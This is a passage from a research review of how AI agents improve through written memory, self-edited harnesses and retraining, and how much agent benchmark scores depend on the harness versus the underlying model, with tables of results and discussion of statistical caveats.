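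| Model | MobileWorld, baseline | MobileWorld, MAPLE | AndroidWorld, baseline | AndroidWorld, MAPLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 14.3% | 28.0% | 45.3% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 25.5% | 28.0% | 55.6% | 60.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Lite | 31.7% | 39.1% | 59.0% | 65.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 53.4% | 60.2% | 71.6% | 75.9% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 62.7% | 59.6% | 77.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.4% | 63.4% | 77.6% | 81.9% |

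On MobileWorld, which has longer and often ambiguous tasks, the four weaker models improved with MAPLE, Opus 4.8 stayed the same and Gemini-3.6-Flash got slightly worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that strong models recover from surprises by exploring, and that the playbook discourages this. Opus and Gemini took fewer steps with MAPLE, which fits that explanation, but Gemini's loss was only five tasks out of 161 and could be chance. On AndroidWorld, where tasks are shorter and more predictable, all six models improved, so the strongest models can still benefit from memory.

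Using the playbook also takes reasoning. When Wang and colleagues gave Gemini-3-Flash-Lite only a minimal thinking budget, MAPLE lowered its MobileWorld score from 29.2% to 22.4%. It's unclear how much of any gain came from the playbook, because the baseline also lacked MAPLE's record of the current task's details and its prediction step.

### Can written memory replace learning in the weights?

Continual learning means that a system keeps learning from experience after its release. Researchers have traditionally taken this to mean updating the weights. Letta's *Continual Learning in Token Space* (2025) argues that agents should learn mainly through changes to the text in their context. Letta sells software for agent memory, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is a serious one. An agent's behavior depends on both its weights and its context, so a lasting change to the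 context also changes how the agent behaves from then on.

Storing lessons as text also has practical advantages. A person can read a bad lesson and delete it, which is much harder with a change spread across billions of weights. A skill file works with more than one model, so an agent can keep it when its developer switches models. Writing a note also doesn't change what the model learned in training. Xu and colleagues, who argue the other side, accept most of this and call retrieval the right choice for products already released.

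Written memory may also improve without any breakthrough. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says newer models use their notes more successfully and are better at finding information in long contexts. It predicts that learning through written memory will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, especially if developers train models to do it. In that case, much of the progress would come from new weights, even though each agent would still run on a frozen model.

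The best argument for learning in the weights is that a lesson learned that way is always available, while a lesson written in notes, like one in a diary, helps only when it is looked up. An agent with thousands of notes still starts every session with the model it had on its first day. If the harness fails to retrieve the right note, the agent works as if the note had never been written.

Xu and colleagues turn part of this into a theorem. Suppose that a law firm uses k standard clauses, and that some house rule determines what happens when any two of them appear in the same contract. There are N = k(k − 1)/2 pairs. The agent has stored the right answer for n of them, and on the others the frozen model, helped by whatever examples the harness retrieves, is right at most a fraction a of the time. The agent's accuracy over all pairs is then at most

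n/N + (1 − n/N) × a

To reach a target accuracy T that is higher than a, the agent needs at least

n ≥ N × (T − a)/(1 − a)

stored examples. With 100 clauses, a = 0.6 and T = 0.9, that is about 3,700 of the 4,950 pairs. With 1,000 clauses it is about 375,000. A model that learns the rule through training needs a number of examples that depends on how complex the rule is, however many pairs there are. If the rule is simple, training needs far fewer examples.

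The result holds only if *a* is lower than *T*. If the frozen model can infer the rule from a few examples, or if someone can write the rule in a skill file, *a* may rise above *T* and the theorem no longer applies. Xu and colleagues state this condition and suggest measuring *a* for each task. The theorem shows how inefficient memory becomes when the agent can store cases but the model can't infer the rule behind them from anything in its context, but it doesn't show that written memory fails on any particular task.

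Experiments have not settled whether it is better to store an agent's lessons in weights or in text. Xu and colleagues cite a comparison in which agents did better with lessons stored in weights, and the gap widened on new types of question. They also cite work in which retrieval was especially effective for adding new facts. They acknowledge that nobody has compared the two approaches on a frontier model with equal computing. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight methods on four kinds of change, including new subject areas, updated facts and the gradual build-up of an agent's experience, and no method was best on all four.

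Xu and colleagues propose using both text and weights. Text would hold information that changes often, belongs to one customer or may need deleting. A separate, controlled process would move lessons into the weights when they are general and lasting enough to justify the cost of retraining and the risk of damaging what the model already knows.

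## Agents that rewrite their own harness, and what retraining adds

A skill file changes one part of the text that a frozen model receives. An agent that writes code can also edit its own harness, including its tools, its control loop and the way it trims its history. If an edit makes the agent better at programming, its next edit may be better too.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove this about a practical agent, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a benchmark test.

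Their first agent ran on a frozen Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, a command line and an editor that could only show or replace whole files. The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first holds only this one, and repeats five steps:

1. **Choose a parent.** The system draws an agent from the archive at random. Agents with higher scores and fewer children are more likely to come up, but every agent has some chance.
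2. **Diagnose.** The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one feature to add.
3. **Edit.** The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent, the child.
4. **Test.** The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on SWE-bench the strongest children go on to another 140.
5. **Archive.** The child joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent. The system discards children that can no longer edit code.

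The agents can't change the program that runs these steps.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, with OpenAI's o3-mini solving the tasks and Claude editing the agent's code. The edits were ordinary engineering changes that let the agents view selected lines of a file, replace a single passage, and make several attempts at a task, from which a model picked the best. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

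Two simpler versions of the system did worse. In one, the first agent made all the edits, even after later agents were better at programming, and progress soon tapered off. In the other, the system kept only the latest agent, so one bad edit held back every agent after it. Two of the edits that led to the best SWE-bench agent, at rounds 4 and 56, lowered the score, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded the agents they produced.

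The edits also helped models that had played no part in the search:

| Model solving SWE-bench tasks | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent that had evolved on Polyglot itself. The improvements were therefore not limited to one benchmark or one model.

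However, the starting harness was weak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor in the first harness, but far better in the evolved one. The first harness evidently limited the newer model, and much of the 30-point gain came from removing that limit. The evolved agent performed about as well as the best open-source agent that people had designed for SWE-bench.

Choosing the best of many agents also inflates the chosen agent's score. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, the score rose 24 points, from 14% to 38%. On the full benchmark it rose 16.5 points, nearly a third less. The SWE-bench score of 50.0% also comes from tasks used in the search, so it is probably somewhat too high.

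A successor, Liu, Liu and colleagues' *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), gives the editing agent more information for each edit. The agent can compare its failures on two tasks, or compare its own attempt with an unrelated agent's attempt at the same task. With the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B, the score on about 60 Polyglot tasks rose from 50.8% to 93.2%, while an earlier method with the same number of tests and edits reached 77.9%. On a subset of SWE-bench, where the starting agent already scored 68.3%, the score rose by only 10 points. The harness that evolved on Polyglot also raised scores on two benchmarks that were not used in the search, from 16.7% to 26.7% on SWE-bench Pro and from 41.7% to 55.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual.

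### Meta-Harness

In Lee, Nair and colleagues' *Meta-Harness* (2026), an agent, Claude Code running on Opus 4.6, writes harnesses for a different model. It chooses which files to read from a folder containing the code, scores and complete transcripts of every harness so far. A typical search tries about 60 harnesses in a few hours.

When the writer could see the transcripts, its best harness for a text classification task scored 56.7% on the examples used in the search, compared with 41.3% when it could see only code and scores. The search needed only four trials to match what the next-best automatic method achieved in 60.

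| Test | Compared with | That harness | Meta-Harness | New tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification, 3 datasets | Best human design | 40.9% | 48.6% | Yes |
| Text classification, 9 other datasets | Same human design | 70.2% | 73.1% | Yes |
| 200 olympiad-level mathematics problems | Keyword search for solved examples | 37.5% | 38.8% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 2, Opus 4.6 | Strongest starting harness | 74.7% | 76.4% | No |
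| Terminal-Bench 2, Haiku 4.5 | Strongest starting harness | 33.7% | 37.6% | No |

The size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. On Terminal-Bench 2, the 1.7-point lead with Opus amounts to one or two of the 89 tasks, and the search had used those same tasks. Opus scored 58.0% in Claude Code on this benchmark, so the gain would have been 18 points if the search had started from Claude Code and ended at the same harness.

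The gain in mathematics came from new information as well as better code. The harness could look up worked solutions in a collection of more than 500,000 problems. Without lookup, the five models averaged 34.1%. Simple keyword search accounts for 3.4 points of the 4.7-point gain, and the code discovered by the harness search adds the other 1.3. Four of the five models had played no part in the harness search, so the retrieval method transferred to new models.

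### An agent that edits the harness it runs on

Meta-Harness relies on a strong model to do the editing, which leaves open whether a model can improve its own harness. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, tested this with four models. Each began with a 49-line harness with one command-line tool and a simple loop. In each of five rounds, the agent attempted 60 new tasks from five very different benchmarks, then read the complete records and edited the harness it was running on. The system accepted any new version that ran, without checking whether it scored higher.

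Xu then tested the harnesses on other tasks from the same benchmarks:

| Model | 49-line harness | Self-edited harness | Engineer-built harness commonly used with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7% | 60.6% | 59.6% (Codex) |
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8% | 59.0% | 58.9% (Claude Code) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2% | 55.1% | 54.3% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5% | 37.2% | 54.8% (Codex) |

The two stronger models gained about 5 points, which is unlikely to be chance, and three separate runs with GPT-5.6 Sol ended within a point of each other. Their rewritten harnesses matched those built by professional engineers. But the 49-line harness was already within about 5 points of the engineers' harnesses, so there was little left to gain.

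For GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the improvement came from tasks where its runs had previously crashed or run out of time. The clearest case is BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark that the agent never saw while editing its harness. In the original harness, 65 tasks failed because a search printed more text than the model could accept. The edited harness cut off long outputs, and the agent then answered 57 of those tasks correctly. The benchmark score rose from 34% to 90%. On the other four unseen benchmarks, the average gain was only 1.6 points, which could be due to chance. For GLM-5.3, by contrast, more than half of the gain came from tasks where it had previously finished with a wrong answer.

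All four models made the most basic repairs within two rounds, adding limits on output length and running time and a way to shorten the history. Later edits were less dependable. Two more rounds on a new benchmark raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on tasks with images and video by 10.4 points, but its average on the original five benchmarks fell by 2.7 points. One new rule had made a whole category of the old tasks impossible to complete.

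Some evolved parts of a harness do very little. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) removed parts one at a time from harnesses that had evolved around two small models. The largest losses came from removing invented tools, a file of lessons and a running record of the work. Most of the rules that forced the model to check or stop made no measurable difference when removed.

### How good the editor has to be

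GPT-5.6 Luna made its harness worse by misreading its failures. In the first round, it added code that deleted old messages from the history. In tasks that involved talking to a user, the code sometimes deleted the user's request, so the agent kept inspecting its surroundings until time ran out. Luna read these long runs as pointless repetition and cut the history further, from 480,000 to 48,000 characters over the next three rounds. The share of runs that timed out rose from 6% to 31%.

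A fixed procedure can protect a weaker editing model from some of these mistakes. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents* (Xue and Yang, 2026) compared two ways of improving a written skill for a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, using the same objective, data and budget. In the fixed pipeline, software decided which attempts the editing model would study, allowed only small edits and kept an edit only if it raised the validation score. In the open-ended version, the editing model decided what to test, what to change and when to stop.

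| Editing model | Mathematics, open-ended | Mathematics, fixed | Search questions, open-ended | Search questions, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | No valid action | 55.7% | No valid action | 65.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 49.2% | 58.9% | 68.1% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.3% | 61.3% | 75.1% | 72.2% |

The original skill scored 30.7% on the mathematics questions and 66.9% on the search questions. With GPT-5.5 as editor, the open-ended version won 12 of 14 comparisons against two fixed pipelines, tied one and lost one by 0.2 points. With the medium-sized editor, the open-ended version lost on both benchmarks. The evidence for this reversal is limited to two benchmarks and one skill format, but Luna's failure when it was free to change a whole harness fits the same pattern.

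GPT-5.5 also needed the feedback. When it rewrote the mathematics skill once, without seeing any attempts, the small model's score fell to 27.4%.

Even an editor that works well can't help if the model is too weak for the task. In Zhou's *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a frozen DeepSeek-V4-Flash rewrote its own harness for several text-based games. Progress rose by 15 to 39 percentage points in four games of moderate difficulty, but not at all in NetHack, a very hard dungeon game. Zhou attributes this failure to both the model's limited ability and the lack of useful feedback, since an agent that almost never makes progress has little to learn from. The gains in the other games may overstate what the harness contributed, because Zhou turned the model's reasoning on for editing but off during play. Some of the improvement may therefore come from reasoning the model did while editing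 and stored as code.

### Recovered ability or new ability?

Researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning adds abilities, and the same question arises for harness changes. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) applies the test used in the reinforcement learning dispute, comparing pass@k before and after a Meta-Harness search.

On LawBench, where the model predicts criminal charges from case descriptions, the new harness raised GPT-OSS-20B's pass@1 by 25 points. Its pass@64 rose by only 3 points, from 53 of 100 tasks to 56. The agent solved seven tasks it hadn't solved before and failed four it had, a difference that could easily be chance. About 21 of the 25 points came from tasks that the agent had also solved at least once in 64 attempts with the original harness, so most of the gain came from the model solving more reliably what it could already solve sometimes.

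In the original harness, the larger GPT-OSS-120B scored 16 points below the improved small model on a single attempt. It drew level at about 11 attempts and led by 4 points at 64. The better harness had made the small model more consistent, but the larger model could still solve more of the tasks given enough attempts.

Harnesses that control a search can do more. One HotpotQA question asked who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original harness repeated the question as its second search and never found the right page in 128 attempts. The new harness searched for a name that had turned up in the first results, found the page 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. A result like this would support M1, the assumption that a new harness can enlarge an agent's reachable set. The model could presumably have read the page all along, so the new ability belongs to the whole agent and comes from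 information the agent previously missed.

Such gains were smaller on hard questions. With 128 attempts at each hard HotpotQA question, Qwen3-8B solved 70.7% in the original harness and at most 73.2% in the selected new ones. Qwen3-32B solved 78.0% in the original harness, and Qwen3-8B did not match that in any of the 40 harnesses from one search. New harnesses helped more on hard AppWorld tasks, where they raised the share solved within 128 attempts from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%.

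Overfitting and extra computing account for much of the rest. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) divides the gains from several search methods into these two causes and a remainder that carries over to new tasks. Overfitting was the main cause on ALFWorld and on a set of research-level mathematics questions. Extra computing was the main cause on the CREATE benchmark, because the harnesses generated more answers. The gains on SWE-bench carried over more clearly to new tasks. In four settings, the evolved harness did worse than the original on new tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should always compare a harness search with using the same budget for more attempts. Zhou cites its finding that the search may not do better than the extra attempts.

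In *HELIX*, Fan and Huang (2026) built 64 harnesses by recombining parts of open-source ones. They gave each of these and the original harness one attempt at 100 programming tasks, all with the same frozen model. The original harness solved 50 tasks, and the best of the others solved 52. Together, the 65 harnesses solved 79 different tasks. Most of the 29 extra tasks may have needed only more attempts rather than a different harness, because the original harness alone solved 72 tasks in a follow-up test that allowed ten attempts at each.

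### Training the model as well

Training changes the model's weights, which notes and harness edits don't, so the frozen-weight corollary no longer applies. During use, the agent attempts its task many times, a verifier scores the attempts, and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights based on the scores. The agent can learn this way without anyone first having to express the lesson as a note or code.

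Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, combined harness rewriting with retraining. A Claude model rewrote the harness around GPT-OSS-120B. When progress stalled, it switched to training GPT-OSS-120B with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

| Task (higher is better) | First harness | Harness changes only | Harness and weights |
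|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting criminal charges, accuracy | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Writing a fast program for a graphics chip, speed score | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Cleaning up gene-activity data, quality score | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

Training the model's weights improved the results on all three tasks, but some gains are more convincing than others. On the criminal charges task, the agent wrote a program to classify the cases. The harness-only version got its large improvement by fitting a conventional text classifier to labelled training examples, so most of its score came from ordinary machine learning. During weight training, the system scored the model's programs on the test cases themselves, so the 70.1% is not a clean measure of performance on new cases.

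On the gene data, the trained model's decisive step was two lines of code that removed negative values and rounded the rest to whole numbers. Hebbar and colleagues note that the harness search never produced this step. But a person could have put those lines in the harness, so the result shows a failure of search more than a limit of frozen weights.

The graphics-chip task is the best candidate for new ability from training. Harness changes barely helped, whereas training cut the program's running time from 12,483 microseconds to 1,017, slightly faster than the previous record of 1,161. But training involved many extra attempts, and the experiment had no control that used the same amount of computing for further harness changes or repeated attempts by the frozen model, so we can't tell whether the frozen model could also have found a fast program.

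SIA also has no version that changes only the weights. *JoMoHa* (2026) includes one, in a system where one model writes harnesses and another solves the tasks. Training only the solver gave 89.5%, training only the harness writer gave 80.5%, and training both gave 97.0%. But training both without the method's extra steps for coordinating them gave 88.5%, slightly worse than training the solver alone.

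*HarnessX* (2026) offers an explanation for why harness changes and training can work better together. Harness changes stop helping once the model can't use better tools, and training stops helping if the harness never lets the model use a new skill. Suppose a model scores 40% in a plain harness and 38% with a new testing tool, because it misuses the tool. A harness search would reject the tool, and training in the plain harness would never give the model practice with it. Training the model with the tool might raise the score to 60%, which neither method would achieve alone. *WHALE* (2026) therefore alternates between searching for a harness with the weights fixed and training the weights with the harness fixed.

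Direct evidence for this explanation is still limited. *CoHARL* (2026) trained a coding model once with a fixed harness and once with a changing set of harnesses, for the same number of steps. The model solved 22 of 110 tasks with the fixed harness and 28 with the changing set, a gap that could be due to chance. When training alternated with changes to a single harness, the model solved only 21. Fan and Huang propose a longer cycle of building harnesses, training the model on the results and rebuilding the harnesses around the new model. They have turned their agents' attempts into 438 training records, including examples of failed repairs, but have not yet trained a model on them.

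Training can also make a model better at editing its own harness. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights both to solve tasks and to edit its own harness. On text classification it did about as well as Meta-Harness, which had used a far stronger model to write the harnesses. A small model that can't yet improve its own harness may therefore be able to learn how, at least for a narrow task.

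## How much of an agent's score comes from the model and how much from the harness

Rewriting a weak harness can raise an agent's score a great deal, but most users choose among finished harnesses that engineers have already tuned. The natural way to measure the effect of that choice is a harness swap: running the same model on the same tasks in a different harness. The result can be hard to interpret because an agent's score varies from run to run even when nothing else changes, so a gap between two harnesses may only reflect that variation.

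### Reruns as a control

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared swapping an agent's harness with rerunning the same agent on the same tasks with nothing changed. They ran seven models in three harnesses. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products with special tools for searching and editing files, and both shorten the history when it grows too long. The third, mini-SWE-agent, has only a command line and never shortens the history. Liu and Han took their tasks from SWE-bench Verified and separated the 45 hardest, which would take a person an hour or more by the benchmark's estimates, from 447 others.

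The table shows the share of the 45 hard tasks that each agent solved. Most agents ran two or three times, and their figures are averages. The last column gives the largest gap between identical runs for each model.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Largest gap between identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23% | 31% | 24% | 4 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 44% | 39% | 35% | 6 points |
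| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 49% | 49% | 42% | 4 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46% | 42% | 40% | 7 points |
| HY4-Preview | 52% | 56% | 50% | 7 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52% | 46% | 60% | 2 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81% | 82% | 84% | 2 points |

In this test, the choice of model affected the score far more than the choice of harness, though the size of the difference depends on which models are tested. Averaged over the seven models, the three harnesses solved between 48% and 50% of the hard tasks. Averaged over the three harnesses, the models ranged from 26% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to 82% for Claude Opus 5.5. HY4-Preview and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both averaged about 53%, and which did better depended on the harness. HY4-Preview solved more tasks in both runs with mini-SWE-agent, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved more in both runs with OpenCode.

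Liu and Han also counted flips, which are tasks that an agent solves in one run and fails in another. At the median, a rerun and a harness swap each flipped 13% of the hard tasks, while a model change flipped 26%. The agents' file edits showed the same pattern. On a scale where 1 means that two attempts edited exactly the same files, reruns scored 0.80, harness swaps 0.79, and model changes 0.74.

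Equal flip rates are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose that an agent solves a task with probability p in one harness and p′ in another. Two runs in the first harness disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), two runs in the second disagree with probability 2p′(1 − p′), and one run in each disagrees with probability p(1 − p′) + p′(1 − p). A swap therefore flips the task more often than an average rerun does by

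(p − p′)²

If a better harness raised the chance of success from 50% to 60% on every task, it would add just one percentage point to the flip rate. The flip rates are good evidence that these harnesses don't greatly change which tasks a model can solve, but they could easily miss a modest gain spread over many tasks.

Average scores on the larger set of tasks are better at detecting such a gain. Across the four models Liu and Han ran on these tasks, the average scores of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Estimates for single models are less precise. The data rule out a gap of more than 5 points in eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses on the same model.

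Even with a few hundred tasks, running each agent only once can give misleading results. In their first runs on the larger set with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a gap that would have been statistically significant on a standard test. Over both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant. With only 45 tasks, a real difference of 13 points would be significant on such a test about half the time.

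With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other harnesses, apparently because of a limit on the length of a single response. Claude Code asked the model to continue when a response reached the limit. OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. With a higher limit, successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which fits this explanation but could be chance.

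With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks but less than 2 points higher on the larger set. The 14-point lead is also the largest of 21 comparisons on the hard tasks, so the true lead is probably smaller.

### Other tests that found small differences

In February 2026, METR checked whether its own general-purpose harnesses gave models shorter time horizons than commercial products would. It compared Claude Code with ReAct, both running Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe, both running GPT-5. In Triframe, several calls to the model propose actions, other calls rate them, and the harness carries out the highest-rated one.

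METR then drew many random samples from the results and recalculated the time horizons for each sample. Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is almost a tie. GPT-5 had a longer horizon in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

This comparison may underestimate the commercial harnesses, because people mostly use them interactively and METR ran them without a user. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering to do more, even though no user was there to reply. METR also used the ordinary GPT-5, and thinks GPT-5-Codex might do better in Codex, though probably not enough to double the time horizon.

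*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared each developer's own harness with a neutral one, deepagents. The 80 tasks came from private company code and from programming contests held after the models' training data ended. Each agent attempted every task twice.

| Model | Developer's harness | Neutral harness | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 points | −10.0 to +7.5 |
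| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 points | −4.4 to +6.9 |

Neither developer's harness had a clear advantage, but the intervals are wide enough to allow a difference of several points either way. The average for Opus 4.8 may also combine two opposite effects, since Anthropic's harness was 9 points behind on the 61 company tasks and 24 points ahead on the 19 contest problems. Randomly relabelling the tasks produced a contrast this large only 0.3% of the time, but Arjmandi chose the split after seeing the results, so a new experiment would have to confirm the contrast.

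Time limits also complicate these comparisons. Arjmandi stopped every run after 20 minutes, which cut off 32 of the 160 Opus runs in the neutral harness and one in Anthropic's. Eleven of the 32 had already produced a working solution, and Arjmandi counted these as successes. Counting them as failures would have lowered the neutral harness's score by about 7 points.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, once each. With the same model, scores differed between harnesses by 0 to 8 points, and only the 8-point gap was of borderline statistical significance. Liu and Han cite a similar result from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, where scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses with one model and by 16.8 points across twelve models in one harness. Those scores came mostly from single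 runs. Liu and Han also cite ten identical runs of one agent whose scores varied by up to 6 points, so some or all of the 4.9-point difference could be noise.

### When the harness makes a large difference

The largest differences in score appear when a harness fails to connect the model to the task properly. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) ran GLM 5.1 on 350 software issues in a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw. The agent solved 19.3% of the issues with a minimal adapter between the harness and the benchmark, and 71.2% with a full adapter.

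The minimal adapter required the model to write its solution as a patch, a text that specifies which lines to change. A wrong line number can make a patch unusable, and the scoring software couldn't apply 69% of the patches the agent submitted. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly and the benchmark's software produced the patch. The 52-point gain shows how much a faulty adapter can understate a model's ability, but it provides little evidence about the choice between two harnesses that both work.

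Zheng and colleagues also compared working harnesses, all with full adapters. The table gives average scores over three runs for six of them. It omits a seventh because an automatic search had tuned it on the test tasks.

| Harness | Qwen 3.6-flash | GLM 5.1 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 62.8% | 73.1% | 81.7% |
| OpenClaw | 60.9% | 71.2% | 79.8% |
| ZeroClaw | 58.3% | 69.7% | 76.1% |
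| DeepSeek Harness | 56.8% | 69.1% | 76.5% |
| nanobot | 52.5% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| GenericAgent | 38.5% | 62.9% | 71.5% |

Hermes Agent scored highest and GenericAgent lowest with all three models, with gaps of 10 to 24 points between them. With 350 tasks and three runs each, chance can't explain gaps this large, so some working harnesses are better than others. Without GenericAgent, the range falls to 4 to 6 points for the two stronger models and 10 for the weakest. GenericAgent was designed to be economical, and with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it cost $12 for the whole benchmark, compared with $36 for Hermes Agent.

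The three harnesses Liu and Han tested were all popular programming products, while Zheng and colleagues tested general-purpose assistants on programming tasks. A narrow choice of harnesses will show smaller differences in score.

Outside programming, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses on questions that require web searches and other tools. One harness was a plain ReAct loop, another had the model write a complete plan before carrying it out, and the third used separate calls to plan, act and review progress. Each agent attempted each question three times.

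The largest gap between the best and worst harness was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. This excludes runs that crashed because of a software defect, which mostly affected the two more elaborate harnesses. If the crashed runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. Counting them lowers a harness's score because of an unrelated bug, but excluding them could inflate the gap if runs on difficult questions crashed more often.

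The agents also had different tools. The ReAct agent had to operate a web browser, while the other two could call a search service, so part of the gap may come from easier access to information. Finally, even if the three harnesses were equally good, their best and worst scores would almost always differ by chance.

How much the harness affects a strong model's score can depend heavily on the type of task. *LongHarness Bench* (2026), which tests reasoning over very long texts, reports that GPT-5.6-sol scored 60% when it answered directly, without a harness, 68% in mini-SWE-agent and 40.5% in OpenCode. The two harnesses were 27.5 points apart, although they performed about equally on average in Liu and Han's programming tests. On one group of tasks, which involved finding an unusual memo, the model scored 44% without a harness, 100% in mini-SWE-agent and 10% in OpenCode.

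Restricting the context window also makes the harness more important. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave a coding agent a window of 20,480 tokens and tested two versions of its harness. One supplied the full conversation, and the other shortened old tool results and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The agent solved 43 of 169 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second, which also helped three other models.

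Shortening the history matters less when the context window is a normal size. In one run with Qwen3.8-27B, mini-SWE-agent filled it on 11 of Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks, but the other harnesses failed most of those 11 too.

Some apparent harness effects could also come from leaked answers. In Liu and Han's early runs with internet access, 71% of attempts by the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real fix from GitHub. Zheng and colleagues found that many task environments still contained later versions of the code, and removing these lowered Opus 4.7's score by as much as 8 points. Both groups closed the leaks before their main comparisons. If an evaluator does not, a harness with better search tools may score higher only because it helps the agent find the leaked answer.

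### Accuracy, cost and explained variance

In August 2026, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared how well the model and the harness each predict agents' scores. They used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of agents on several benchmarks. They first predicted accuracy from the benchmark and the cost of the run. Adding the name of the harness improved these predictions more than adding the name of the model did.

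Controlling for price before comparing the model with the harness removes much of the model's contribution, because better models tend to cost more. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the harness has a larger effect on accuracy. Suppose that one model always scores 80% and costs $10 per run, another always scores 50% and costs $1, and the harness makes no difference. Price alone then predicts every score, so adding the model's name can't improve the prediction, even though the model causes the entire 30-point gap.

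The analysis can help someone with a fixed budget decide whether changing the harness or changing the model is likely to improve accuracy more. In the strongest cases, Gundlach and colleagues found that a specialised harness matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the cost. But most of the specialised harnesses ran on only one benchmark, and some may have been too closely fitted to it. The results also depend on which general-purpose harness served as the baseline.

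*Agent Evaluation Reliability* uses data from the same leaderboard but doesn't control for price. Across nine pooled benchmarks, it found about a 50% probability that scores varied more between models than between harnesses. Each benchmark had only two or three harnesses, so this probably reflects a lack of data more than a true tie.

Random variation between runs can affect an agent's score more than either the model or the harness does. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), about 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between runs with the same setup. The experiment also varied how much the agent was told about the task, and this affected scores more than the choice of model did on all four tasks. Anyone comparing two harnesses therefore has to make sure that both give the agent the same information.

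The cost of an agent can depend heavily on the harness even when accuracy does not. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard programming tasks, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per attempt as OpenCode. Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, a difference that Liu and Han could not distinguish from chance. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the same tasks, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

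Part of an agent's token use comes from the instructions and tool descriptions that the harness sends with every call. These take up 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent still used the most tokens overall, because it needed 141 calls per task, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and each call repeats the growing history.

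Cost measurements can be badly wrong because harnesses count tokens differently. The first version of Arjmandi's paper reported that the neutral harness cost 2.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's and 1.8 times as much as OpenAI's, but the software had counted some stored tokens twice. The corrected ratios are 1.3 to 1.6 for Anthropic and 1.2 for OpenAI, and the Anthropic ratio is uncertain because records for 58 runs are missing.

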